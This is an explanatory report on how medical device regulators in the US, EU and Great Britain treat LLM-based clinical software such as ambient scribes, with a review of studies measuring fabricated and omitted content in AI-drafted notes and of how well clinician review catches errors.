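# How medical device regulators are approaching generative models that can fabricate clinical content

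## How medical devices are regulated and where generated text enters

A medical device is a product that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Pacemakers and bandages are devices, and so is some software. Governments require manufacturers to ensure that a device is safe and works as claimed before they sell it, and to monitor it afterwards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees this. In the European Union, national authorities share this oversight with independent assessment organisations under a common regulation. The UK regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

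Hospitals and general practices now use software built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and generate output piece by piece according to learned probabilities. The software drafts consultation notes and radiology reports, summarises records and answers patients' questions. Sometimes the text contains a symptom that nobody mentioned or a finding that nobody made. Regulators tend to call this hallucination or confabulation. A plainer word is fabrication, meaning content in a generated clinical text that is not supported by its source, such as a conversation, record or image. The opposite error is omission, when the text leaves out something clinically relevant that is in the source.

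Device law is much older than generative AI devices, which FDA took up at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. According to the transcript, FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the members discussed how to test such devices before sale, manage their risks and monitor them in use.

### What makes a product a medical device

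The US, the EU and Great Britain all start with a product's intended purpose when defining a medical device. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (the MDR) has a similar list of medical purposes and says that software can be a device. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply, and the government's guide to them, *Medical devices: how to comply with legal requirements in Great Britain*, lists the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease, along with comparable purposes for injury and disability.

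None of these definitions depends on how the product works inside, so a program of hand-written rules and an LLM that do the same medical job are equally devices. The product doesn't need any hardware of its own. An EU coordination group of national regulators revised its advice on when software counts as a device in June 2025. The European Commission lists the document on its *Guidance* page and warns there that such advice is not legally binding. The MHRA provides British manufacturers with guidance on stand-alone software, including apps.

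A product's intended purpose ("intended use" in US law) determines whether it is a medical device. The intended purpose is what the manufacturer says the product is for in its labelling, instructions and promotion. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. Adding "for making incisions in the cornea" to the label gives the scalpel a narrower indication, which can affect how FDA classifies it. A sales representative can also convey an indication orally.

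Manufacturers of generative software therefore have some control over whether device law applies to them. One company may sell a general-purpose LLM, known in the field as a foundation model, for writing emails and code and claim no medical purpose for it. A second company may build a product on that model and market it for suggesting diagnoses. The second company is making a medical device, but the first generally is not, even though both products use the same model to generate text.

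### Routes to market

Once a product is a device, its risk class decides how much checking it needs before sale.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes, lowest first | I, II, III | I, IIa, IIb, III | I, IIa, IIb, III |
| Who reviews before sale | FDA, unless the device type is exempt | A notified body; for most class I devices, nobody | An approved body; for most class I devices, nobody |
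| Result | Clearance, De Novo grant or approval | CE mark | UKCA mark, or an accepted CE mark |

In the United States, FDA has classified about 1,700 generic types of device. All of them come under general controls, which require the manufacturer to register its site, list its products, follow good manufacturing practice and label the device properly. About three quarters of class I devices need no submission to FDA before sale. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular performance test. Class III is for products that sustain life, sit inside the body or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

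FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes three main routes for the rest. Most class II devices go through a 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it in intended use, technology and, where needed, test performance. If FDA agrees, it clears the device. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification, in which FDA decides whether general and special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, for which the manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. Every premarket approval application includes clinical evidence, but only some 510(k) and De Novo submissions do.

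Nearly all devices that need FDA review go through the 510(k) pathway. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, an older law article, put the share at 98%. According to the article, FDA can still clear a device whose technology differs from its predicate's if the new device is at least as safe and effective and the difference does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

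That proviso can be hard for generative software to meet. Suppose the predicate marks suspected fractures on an X-ray and the new product drafts the whole radiology report. The predicate can miss a fracture or mark one that is not there. The new product can also describe a lung nodule that does not exist, or a comparison with an earlier scan that nobody took. These errors seem to raise different questions of safety, so the manufacturer may have to use De Novo instead. Once FDA grants the first De Novo request for a given kind of device, competitors can use that device as their predicate, and the special controls FDA writes for it apply to them too.

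In the European Union, the manufacturer of a class I device generally assesses the product itself, declares that it conforms to the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and applies the CE mark. For devices in class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, examines technical documentation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. No EU agency does the job that FDA does. The boundary between class I and class IIa therefore matters most for software, because generally nobody outside the company examines a class I product before sale.

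**Great Britain.** The British classes resemble the EU's because the 2002 Regulations derive from an older EU directive that the MDR replaced, but the two sets of rules can put the same product in different classes. Manufacturers again declare conformity themselves for devices in the lowest class, unless the device is sterile or has a measuring function. An approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, assesses devices in higher classes, which then carry the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark.

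*Medical devices: conformity assessment and the UKCA mark*, the government's guide to this step, gives the manufacturer of a class IIa device four options. The approved body can test each product or batch, audit production, audit final inspection, or audit the full quality system. Batch testing suits syringes but makes little sense for software, because every copy is identical and the uncertainty is about what the copies will produce. For class III devices, a full quality audit also includes examining the design dossier. Manufacturers of devices in every class must hold clinical data to support their claims, register the device with MHRA and report serious incidents.

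More than 90% of the devices registered for use in Britain carry a European CE mark, which Britain has accepted since Brexit under a series of time limits. The government's *Timelines for acceptance of CE marked medical devices in Great Britain (GB)* (2026) gives the current limits. Britain will accept devices that comply with the MDR until 30 June 2030, and devices certified under the older directive until 30 June 2028 or until their certificate expires, whichever comes first.

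Britain plans to drop those dates. On 21 October 2026 MHRA announced that Britain would recognise MDR-compliant devices indefinitely, with the UKCA route remaining as an alternative. The policy is settled, as Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026) reports, but it is not yet law. According to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026), Parliament still has to approve the change, which MHRA hopes to complete before the June 2028 deadline. Of 1,056 responses to the consultation, 608 supported indefinite recognition for every device in scope and 335 opposed it. Seven of the nine patient groups that replied opposed broad recognition, and the government's response records concerns about safety and accountability if devices receive no further British review.

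For generative software the upshot is that a notified body in, say, Germany or the Netherlands may be the only outside organisation to examine a product before British clinicians use it. (Northern Ireland follows EU device rules and requires a CE mark in any case.)

### A consultation about chest pain

An invented case will help make the rest concrete. A 58-year-old man sees his GP for ten minutes. For two weeks he has felt a tightness across his chest when he climbs stairs, and it goes within a few minutes if he stops. His father had a heart attack at 52. He takes ramipril for his blood pressure and gave up his statin in the spring because his legs ached. The GP asks about breathlessness, and he says he gets a little on hills. She does not ask whether the pain spreads to his arm or jaw. She measures his blood pressure at 152/90, hears normal heart sounds, arranges an ECG for that afternoon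 and tells him to call an ambulance if the pain comes on at rest.

The GP's computer is running an ambient scribe, which is software that records a consultation and drafts the note or letter. The official UK term is ambient voice technology. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and an LLM turns the transcript into a note under the usual headings. In the next step, clinician review, the GP has a minute or so to read the draft, correct it and accept it into the record.

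The draft is fluent and mostly right, but it contains two fabrications: "no radiation to arm or jaw", which nobody asked about, and "relieved by GTN spray", though the man has never had this heart medicine. It also omits his father's heart attack. A hospital doctor reading the note next week would see what seems to be an existing diagnosis of angina, a reassuring answer to a question the GP never asked, and no family history.

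It is debatable whether this scribe is a medical device, because producing a record may not by itself count as a medical purpose. The case for calling it a device becomes far stronger if the vendor adds a line at the end of the draft that reads "Consider urgent referral for suspected angina." The model and the recording are the same, but the product now offers decision support, meaning information or recommendations for diagnosis or treatment.

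### How a language model produces the note

An LLM works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes in everything so far: the developer's instructions, the transcript and the part of the note already produced. From this it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ* / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ* / *T*)

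Here *sᵢ* is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, which the developer chooses. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a page of notes.

The random draw is the main reason one recording can give two different notes. In a hypothetical example, a draft has reached "relieved by", and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "rest" a probability of 90% and "GTN" 10%, so one draft in ten continues with "GTN". Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a draft with "GTN" in the history may well go on to list the spray among the man's medicines. Halving the temperature cuts the chance of "GTN" to about 1.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time and most of the variation disappears, though small differences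 in the arithmetic on shared servers can leave some.

This consistency does not make the note true. GPs usually ask whether chest pain spreads, so notes about chest pain very often contain "no radiation to arm or jaw". For a model trained on such notes, that phrase can be the most likely continuation even when the transcript doesn't mention whether the pain spread, and at zero temperature it would then appear in every draft. Most of the draft is right because the transcript strongly shifts the probabilities towards what the man and his doctor said. The basic procedure doesn't compare each sentence with the transcript, but developers can add a separate step that does.

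### Two features that strain device law

One difficulty is that nobody can list the scribe's outputs in advance. A conventional device might read an ECG and report either "atrial fibrillation" or "no atrial fibrillation". Its manufacturer can run it on 1,000 recordings that cardiologists have already read, count the errors of each kind and give a regulator two percentages that describe its behaviour fairly well. But if the scribe's chest pain note has just 40 places where either of two wordings would do, there are 2⁴⁰ possible notes, about 1.1 trillion, from one ten-minute recording, and the next patient will describe the pain differently.

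In an August 2026 discussion paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that the traditional method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical for generative devices because the range of both is too large.

The other difficulty is that a false sentence can read as well as a true one. A failing thermometer often shows a blank screen or an absurd number, so the nurse gets another. The false phrase "No radiation to arm or jaw" is grammatical, medically sensible and in the right part of the note. The software generated it by the same procedure as the accurate phrases around it, so nothing has malfunctioned. Someone has to compare the note with the consultation to find the error. The GP can do that from memory if she reads the note closely that same afternoon, while other patients wait. A hospital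 doctor who has only the note cannot. Incident reporting is also limited by this, because a manufacturer can tell the MHRA about a fabricated symptom only after somebody has noticed it.

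## What counts as fabrication in a clinical record and how often it occurs

A fabrication is content that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. "No radiation to arm or jaw" is a fabrication even if it is correct for the man with chest pain.

### Fabrication and other errors

Other errors can make the same note wrong in different ways.

| Error | How it could look in the chest pain note |
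|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Relieved by GTN spray", though nobody mentioned a spray |
| Omission | Nothing about his father's heart attack |
| Mishearing | "Stopped statin because legs itched", when he said they ached |
| Wrong speaker | "Reports pain at rest", when the GP was telling him what to do if that happened |
| Unsupported inference | "Impression: stable angina", though the GP named no diagnosis |

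A misheard or misattributed remark also leaves the note with content that the recording does not support. Researchers usually count these errors separately, because they originate in something that was said, and a better microphone or better speaker recognition might have prevented them. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for information with no basis in the audio, such as "no chest pain" when nobody discussed chest pain. It uses "factual inaccuracy" for a summary that contradicts the audio, for instance by turning a year of symptoms into a week.

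Some errors fit none of these categories well. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who proposes a thumb splint, then immediately takes it back and chooses a brace. Two commercial scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. The clinician did mention the splint, so the scribes did not invent it, but the note is still false. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists keeping a statement that was later corrected among the faults clinicians should look for.

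The hardest boundary to draw is between inference and fabrication. If a patient says "Glucophage" and the note says "metformin", nobody would object, because they are the same drug. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) goes further and accepts any diagnosis that a trained clinician would reasonably draw from the symptoms, such as likely peptic ulcer disease in a patient who has burning upper abdominal pain and takes antacids. "Stable angina" would probably also be accepted for a patient whose chest tightens on the stairs and eases with rest, since that is the textbook description.

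The researchers work for Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software. They have a point, because doctors write notes this way and a scribe that only repeated what it heard would produce poor ones. But a colleague who reads "Impression: stable angina" will take it for the GP's judgement, when the GP may have suspected a strained muscle and ordered the ECG to be safe.

### An examination performed in silence

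Suppose the GP listens to the man's heart, hears nothing wrong and makes no comment, and the draft still includes "heart sounds normal". That statement is true, but nothing in the recording supports it.

This is a fabrication under the definition, and it is better to keep the definition strict here. The scribe had only the audio, which gave no more basis for the phrase than if the GP had never used her stethoscope. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three commercial scribes they audited put physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note has a physical examination section that describes the rash.

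The studies would classify the silent examination differently. Under Draper and colleagues' definition, it is a hallucination. Vachhani and colleagues' proposed rule is ambiguous because it allows standard summary phrases but not procedures that nobody mentioned. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians whether their drafts contained "inaccurate, undiscussed" information, and a physician who remembered listening to the heart would answer no. The GP can vouch for the phrase and take responsibility for it when she accepts the note, but a tester who has only the recording can't confirm that the examination took place.

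A note can also match its recording and still be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers tested two scribes on simulated visits in which the interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe's notes contained 11 of the mistakes, and the other's contained 12. The scribes did not fabricate these errors, but a check against the interpreter's English would miss them.

### A count by sentence

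*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest sentence-by-sentence check of LLM-written notes, covering 12,999 sentences in 450 notes. A mid-2023 version of GPT-4, with the temperature set to zero, wrote the notes from transcripts, mostly of mock UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

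They found 191 unsupported sentences, or 1.47%, and graded 84 of them (44%) as major errors. Of the 191, 82 contained invented content and 56 negated a clinically relevant fact. In the chest pain case, a negation would be "no breathlessness" for a man who gets breathless on hills. The remaining sentences mixed up unrelated topics or supplied a cause that nobody had given. The team uses the word "fabrication" only for the 82, but all 191 lacked support in the transcript. Major errors were most common in the plan, where colleagues look for what to do next.

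There were 1,712 omissions, nine times the number of fabrications. The omission rate, 3.45%, was only a little over twice the fabrication rate because it is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes. A fabrication was more likely to be serious than an omission, but the reviewers still found more major omissions (286) than major fabrications (84).

The 1.47% figure pools 18 experiments of 25 notes each, so it is not the error rate of any one product. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and in another the model tried to repair a deliberately bad note. All the authors worked for Tortus AI and were testing prompts and workflows for its software.

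Results varied widely between experiments. Asgari and colleagues counted 54 fabrications in 25 notes when GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. They counted three in a later set-up with a structured output format and detailed writing rules. Both set-ups used GPT-4, so a vendor can change the fabrication rate a great deal without changing the model.

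### From sentences to notes

Doctors sign whole notes, so it helps to convert the sentence rate into a rate per note. The average note had about 29 sentences, which gives:

29 × 0.0147 ≈ 0.43 fabricated sentences per note

Some notes will have several and others none. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being fabricated, the share of notes with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

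A fabrication rate of 1.47% of sentences could mean that about 35% of notes contain a fabrication. By the same calculation, about 17% of notes could contain a major one.

The real shares are probably lower because fabrications cluster. One invention, like the GTN spray, can lead to another in the same note. Fabrications also clustered by set-up. The 25 notes from the fact-extraction experiment made up under 6% of the total but contained 28% of the fabrications.

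### What commercial scribes get wrong

Commercial scribes also omit far more than they invent, at least when people count the errors. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two popular products on 11 scripts based on real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's lines and then reviewed the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors, with at least one in 70% of the notes. Of the errors, 88 were omissions and 10 were additions, the category closest to fabrication. The study did not grade the errors by severity.

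Draper and colleagues played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven AI scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. Every product made errors. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors and hallucinations 7.8%, including one that recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. Four doctors rated every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). About 19% of hallucinations had an average score of 4 or more, against 5% of omissions. Four of the seven scribes also suggested a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, each once and all in a consultation about the prostate.

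The best figure for real clinics comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used the same AI scribe and rated 356 of their own draft notes, usually on the day of the visit. Taylor reports hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts and accidental omissions in 18%. The physicians also rated how much harm an error could do if uncorrected, from 0 to 5, and 2.5% of drafts had a hallucination rated 4 or 5.

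These physicians knew what had happened in the room, unlike outside reviewers. But they were volunteers and early adopters who judged from memory without checking a transcript, so they may well have missed some errors.

In the most recent and most elaborate of these audits, Fox and colleagues put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026, producing 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each important candidate, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31.3% of notes contained at least one of these. That percentage covers every kind of failure, including omissions. Additions made up 29% of the surviving candidates.

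Some of the errors could be dangerous. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. An ECG the patient still had to book appeared as done. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

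The scribes had no access to patient records, which could have supplied some of the names they guessed. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked 33 of the findings and upheld 32. They also judged 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, without knowing which ones those were, and considered all 13 genuine. Either the AI reviewers were too strict or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error, but the check doesn't show which.

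In Canada, the Ontario government's purchasing agency and its partners tested 20 AI scribes before approving them for purchase by healthcare providers. The auditor general reviewed the results in May 2026. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the tests used two simulated conversations and that every product had some problem with accuracy.

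Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 AI scribes audited invented content, such as referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Each product wrote two notes, one for each of two conversations. If the products were equally likely to fabricate and their two notes were independent, nine out of 20 would correspond to a fabrication in roughly one note in four, though an estimate from only two conversations is very rough. Physicians objected that the audit ignored their duty to review the notes, but this does not affect the figures, which are for unreviewed drafts.

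### Why published rates are hard to compare

The main results use different units and different judges.

| Study | Notes tested | Who judged | Result for fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, nearly all by GPT-4 | Two doctors per sentence | 1.47% of sentences |
| Biro and colleagues | 44, two scribes | Residents, then two reviewers | 8% of errors were additions |
| Draper and colleagues | 56, seven scribes | Researchers, with four doctors grading severity | 7.8% of errors |
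| Taylor | 356, one scribe | The physician who saw the patient | 11.5% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, three scribes | AI models, with clinicians checking a sample | 29% of findings were additions |

A share of errors is the least informative of these units. If a vendor halves its omissions and changes nothing else, fabrications become a larger share of the errors even though the notes have improved. Other studies use different units. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of a scribe that also uses video, reports 46 wrong entries among 2,160 data points, or about 2%, which can't be compared with 1.47% of sentences. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

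The instructions given to the judge may matter even more. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of their notes and had the same model review them twice. The original instruction told the model to refute a candidate wherever that was defensible, and it confirmed 9.3%. When asked instead whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, it confirmed 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. Fox and colleagues do not call either figure the true rate, and there is no independent standard to settle it.

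The measured rate of fabrication depends largely on whether inferences count. Vachhani and colleagues used an AI judge to score notes from 100 consultations twice. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge accepted only explicit statements and 9.1% when it also accepted reasonable clinical inference. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%, which Vachhani and colleagues take as evidence that the literal rule is wrong. The rule is surely wrong for synonyms but less clearly so for diagnoses, since agreement between the annotators and the lenient rule may only mean that both accepted the same guesses.

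Severity scales also differ, and clinicians disagree even when they use the same one. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, applied Asgari and colleagues' test to errors planted in AI answers to health questions. Two reviewers judged each of 117 answers, and the pairs agreed on 69.2%. They disagreed about fabricated evidence, among other error types, because it can make a reader more confident without changing the treatment. A figure such as "44% major" therefore depends partly on who did the grading.

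### Have rates fallen?

Errors and omissions in generated notes both fell from older language models to GPT-4. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier test by Moramarco and colleagues, on the same set of mock consultations, in which the model BART made 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note. The GPT-4 experiments averaged about 0.4 fabricated sentences and 3.8 omissions per note. The two teams counted slightly differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap in errors.

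It is much less certain how the rate has changed since then, because no later study repeats the sentence count with a newer model. Fox and colleagues used the same mock consultations, and 43.4% of those notes had at least one confirmed failure of some kind. But they counted different things by a different method, so this is not evidence of a rise. They also couldn't find out which version of each product they were testing. Current models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 and may well fabricate less when they write notes. The 2026 audit shows only that commercial scribes still fabricate allergies and examinations.

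It is also unclear whether AI scribes fabricate more than doctors do. In the one experiment where clinicians wrote the notes from transcripts, Asgari and colleagues found that the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than GPT-4's notes. But Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison, by Palm and colleagues, that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

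In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from the same recordings, and raters who did not know the source preferred the human notes in all five cases, HealthDay reports. The raters scored overall quality, so an AI scribe could have lost marks for poor organisation as well as for inventing content.

### Documented cases

The tests above used actors or uncorrected drafts. Public reports that trace a fabrication into a real patient's record are much rarer, partly because someone has to notice the false entry first.

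The best documented case is from England. In 2025 a man without diabetes was invited to a diabetic eye screening. A nurse asked about his diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day, and they checked his records. He later found that the diagnosis came from a summary marked as "generated by Annie AI", a tool from the company Anima Health, according to Patient Safety Learning, which quotes his account to Fortune. The entry dated from about the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary also gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City", with an invented postcode.

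The false summary is well established, because the patient obtained his records and an NHS representative acknowledged the error. The link to the screening invitation is a plausible inference, and Fortune (2025) presents it as one. The cause can be described in more than one way. The representative, Dr Matthew Noble, called it a "one-off case of human error" and said a member of staff had spotted the mistake and was correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. If so, the software fabricated the diagnosis, and it entered the record even though clinician review had caught it.

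Staff reports suggest that less dramatic cases are common. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen hallucinations. Their examples involved drug allergies, blood pressure readings, smoking status and details about the care of an unrelated disease. The survey relied on staff's memory, so it can't give a rate per note, and staff could report only the errors they had noticed.

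## Ambient scribes in use and what clinician review catches

When asked about fabrication, hospitals and vendors usually point out that a clinician signs every note. How well clinicians catch errors depends partly on where the errors start, because some are much easier to see in a finished draft than others.

### From the microphone to the record

An ambient scribe records the consultation through a phone or desk microphone, and whatever the microphone misses is missing from every later step. If a man with chest pain only nods when the GP asks about breathlessness, the recording contains the question but no answer, and the language model may supply one. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK GPs from August 2025, scribe users reported errors most often in consultations with several people present, followed by complex histories and consultations in other languages.

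Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript and labels the speakers. It is prone to errors with drug names and with short words that are crucial to the meaning. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test result that read "null demyelination". The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The word may have been lost in the transcript or later, in the draft. Some newer models turn audio directly into a note, which may leave a reviewer with no transcript to check the note against.

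In the drafting step, an LLM combines the transcript with the vendor's instructions and a template, which clinicians often write themselves. In an evaluation led by Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, clinicians could also paste in an old anonymised note, and the software copied its style and headings. A template with an "Examination" heading may make the model more likely to put something under it, which would help explain why Fox and colleagues found examinations in notes of telephone calls.

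Some scribes also retrieve information from the patient's record, such as medicines, allergies and earlier letters. NHS England now prefers scribes built into record systems to stand-alone ones, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. Retrieval could have prevented the invented GTN spray, since the man's medicines list doesn't include one. But if nobody had updated the list, retrieval could also have added an error by including the statin he gave up in the spring. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) covers a study of a generative tool inside a hospital record system. The tool regularly fabricated clinical details and did not use most of the record.

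The clinician then reviews the draft and files it. Mistakes can be filed even after someone notices them, as with the false diabetes diagnosis in England, where a member of staff reportedly spotted the error and then saved the wrong version. Once an error such as "relieved by GTN spray" is in the record, the next scribe can retrieve it as a fact, and checking the new note against its source will not catch the error because the source now contains it.

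### How widely clinicians use scribes

Scribe use in British general practice seems to have grown very fast. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs used a scribe in August 2025. Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026) reports a later survey by Queen Mary University of London, in which 40% of 598 GPs used a scribe and another 23% had used one in the past. Current users ran the scribe in 60% of their consultations on average. If they see as many patients as other GPs, scribes are used in about 24% of all consultations (0.40 × 0.60). The two surveys recruited different GPs, so the true rise may be smaller than it looks.

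Clinicians in England use 27 different scribes, by Stanciuc's count. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, and nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment were not aware of a scribe. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), notes that this could mean either that the clinician had no scribe or that nobody mentioned it.

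Use of ambient scribes varies widely across American health systems. At UW Health in Wisconsin, 556 practitioners had an ambient scribe by January 2026 and used it for 64.2% of the notes it could have written, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026) in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. The number using a remote human scribe there fell from 250 to 35. In an academic emergency department described in the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, physicians used the ambient scribe in only 11.2% of eligible encounters, and the most frequent tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of that use. There seems to be no comparable count for the EU, where each country runs its own health service.

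### Effects on time, burnout and note quality

The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of scribes in late 2025. In the first, which ran for two months from November 2024, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX, the time fell by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Physicians used either scribe in only about a third of visits, so these averages probably understate the time saved in visits where they used one.

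Scores for burnout and workload improved slightly with both products, though two of Nabla's three improvements were also consistent with no effect. The researchers also asked how often the notes contained clinically significant inaccuracies. The average answer was 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, or roughly "occasionally".

The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller, with 66 practitioners, but it lasted 24 weeks. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone starts without the scribe and groups switch to it on staggered dates in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the main results. Practitioners spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less on notes each day with the scribe, made by Abridge. Their score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional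 fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant under the trial's rules. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but Afshar and Baumann found that the reduction shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer significant when they excluded the most extreme 3% of observations.

The Wisconsin team also had a language model score 7,966 notes for quality. The mean score for accuracy, which covers fabrication, was 4.44 out of 5. This average is good but doesn't show how many notes contained fabricated content.

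The London evaluation focused more on how clinicians spent their time in appointments. Observers timed 104 clinicians at five NHS sites, first without a scribe and then with one from Tortus AI. GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the median share of an appointment spent talking to or examining the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, and that appointments were 8% shorter. The study had no randomised control group, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the difference.

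In an earlier phase of the hospital's evaluation, which used actors as patients, the share of clinic notes that raters judged good or very good rose from 43% to 100%. Ratings did not improve consistently in real clinics, and the raters disagreed so much that the team stopped scoring. The final phase covered more than 17,000 encounters and relied on clinicians' opinions of the notes.

Work from 2026 mostly points to smaller time savings than the early publicity suggested. A study in JAMA compared clinicians at five US academic centres before and after some of them adopted a scribe. TechTarget reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, and about 27 fewer in primary care. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) states that these savings are per eight-hour session and that after-hours work did not change significantly. The JAMA study did not assess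 note quality.

Some studies found no gain in efficiency. *Does AI make clinicians more efficient?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports no significant difference in use of the record system between 112 clinicians with DAX Copilot and 103 without it at Atrium Health in North Carolina.

In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no control group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a meta-analysis, pooled results and concluded that a new study could plausibly find no benefit. Still, both randomised trials found improvements in exhaustion, so a real but modest effect seems likely.

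These studies barely examine whether the signed notes were true. A health system can learn from them that its doctors will probably be less tired and save perhaps a quarter of an hour a day, but not how many fabrications those doctors will sign.

### Reading the draft and remembering the consultation

Clinician review protects patients from fabricated content only if the clinician reads the draft, remembers the consultation well enough to judge it, notices the error and corrects it before anyone acts on it. Regulators in Britain and the US give legal weight to this review, so it matters how reliably clinicians complete each step.

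Clinicians read at least some of what they sign. In a randomised trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries, they edited 48 of 58 drafts. But an edit doesn't prove that anyone read the whole note, because a doctor can correct a dose in the plan without having read the history.

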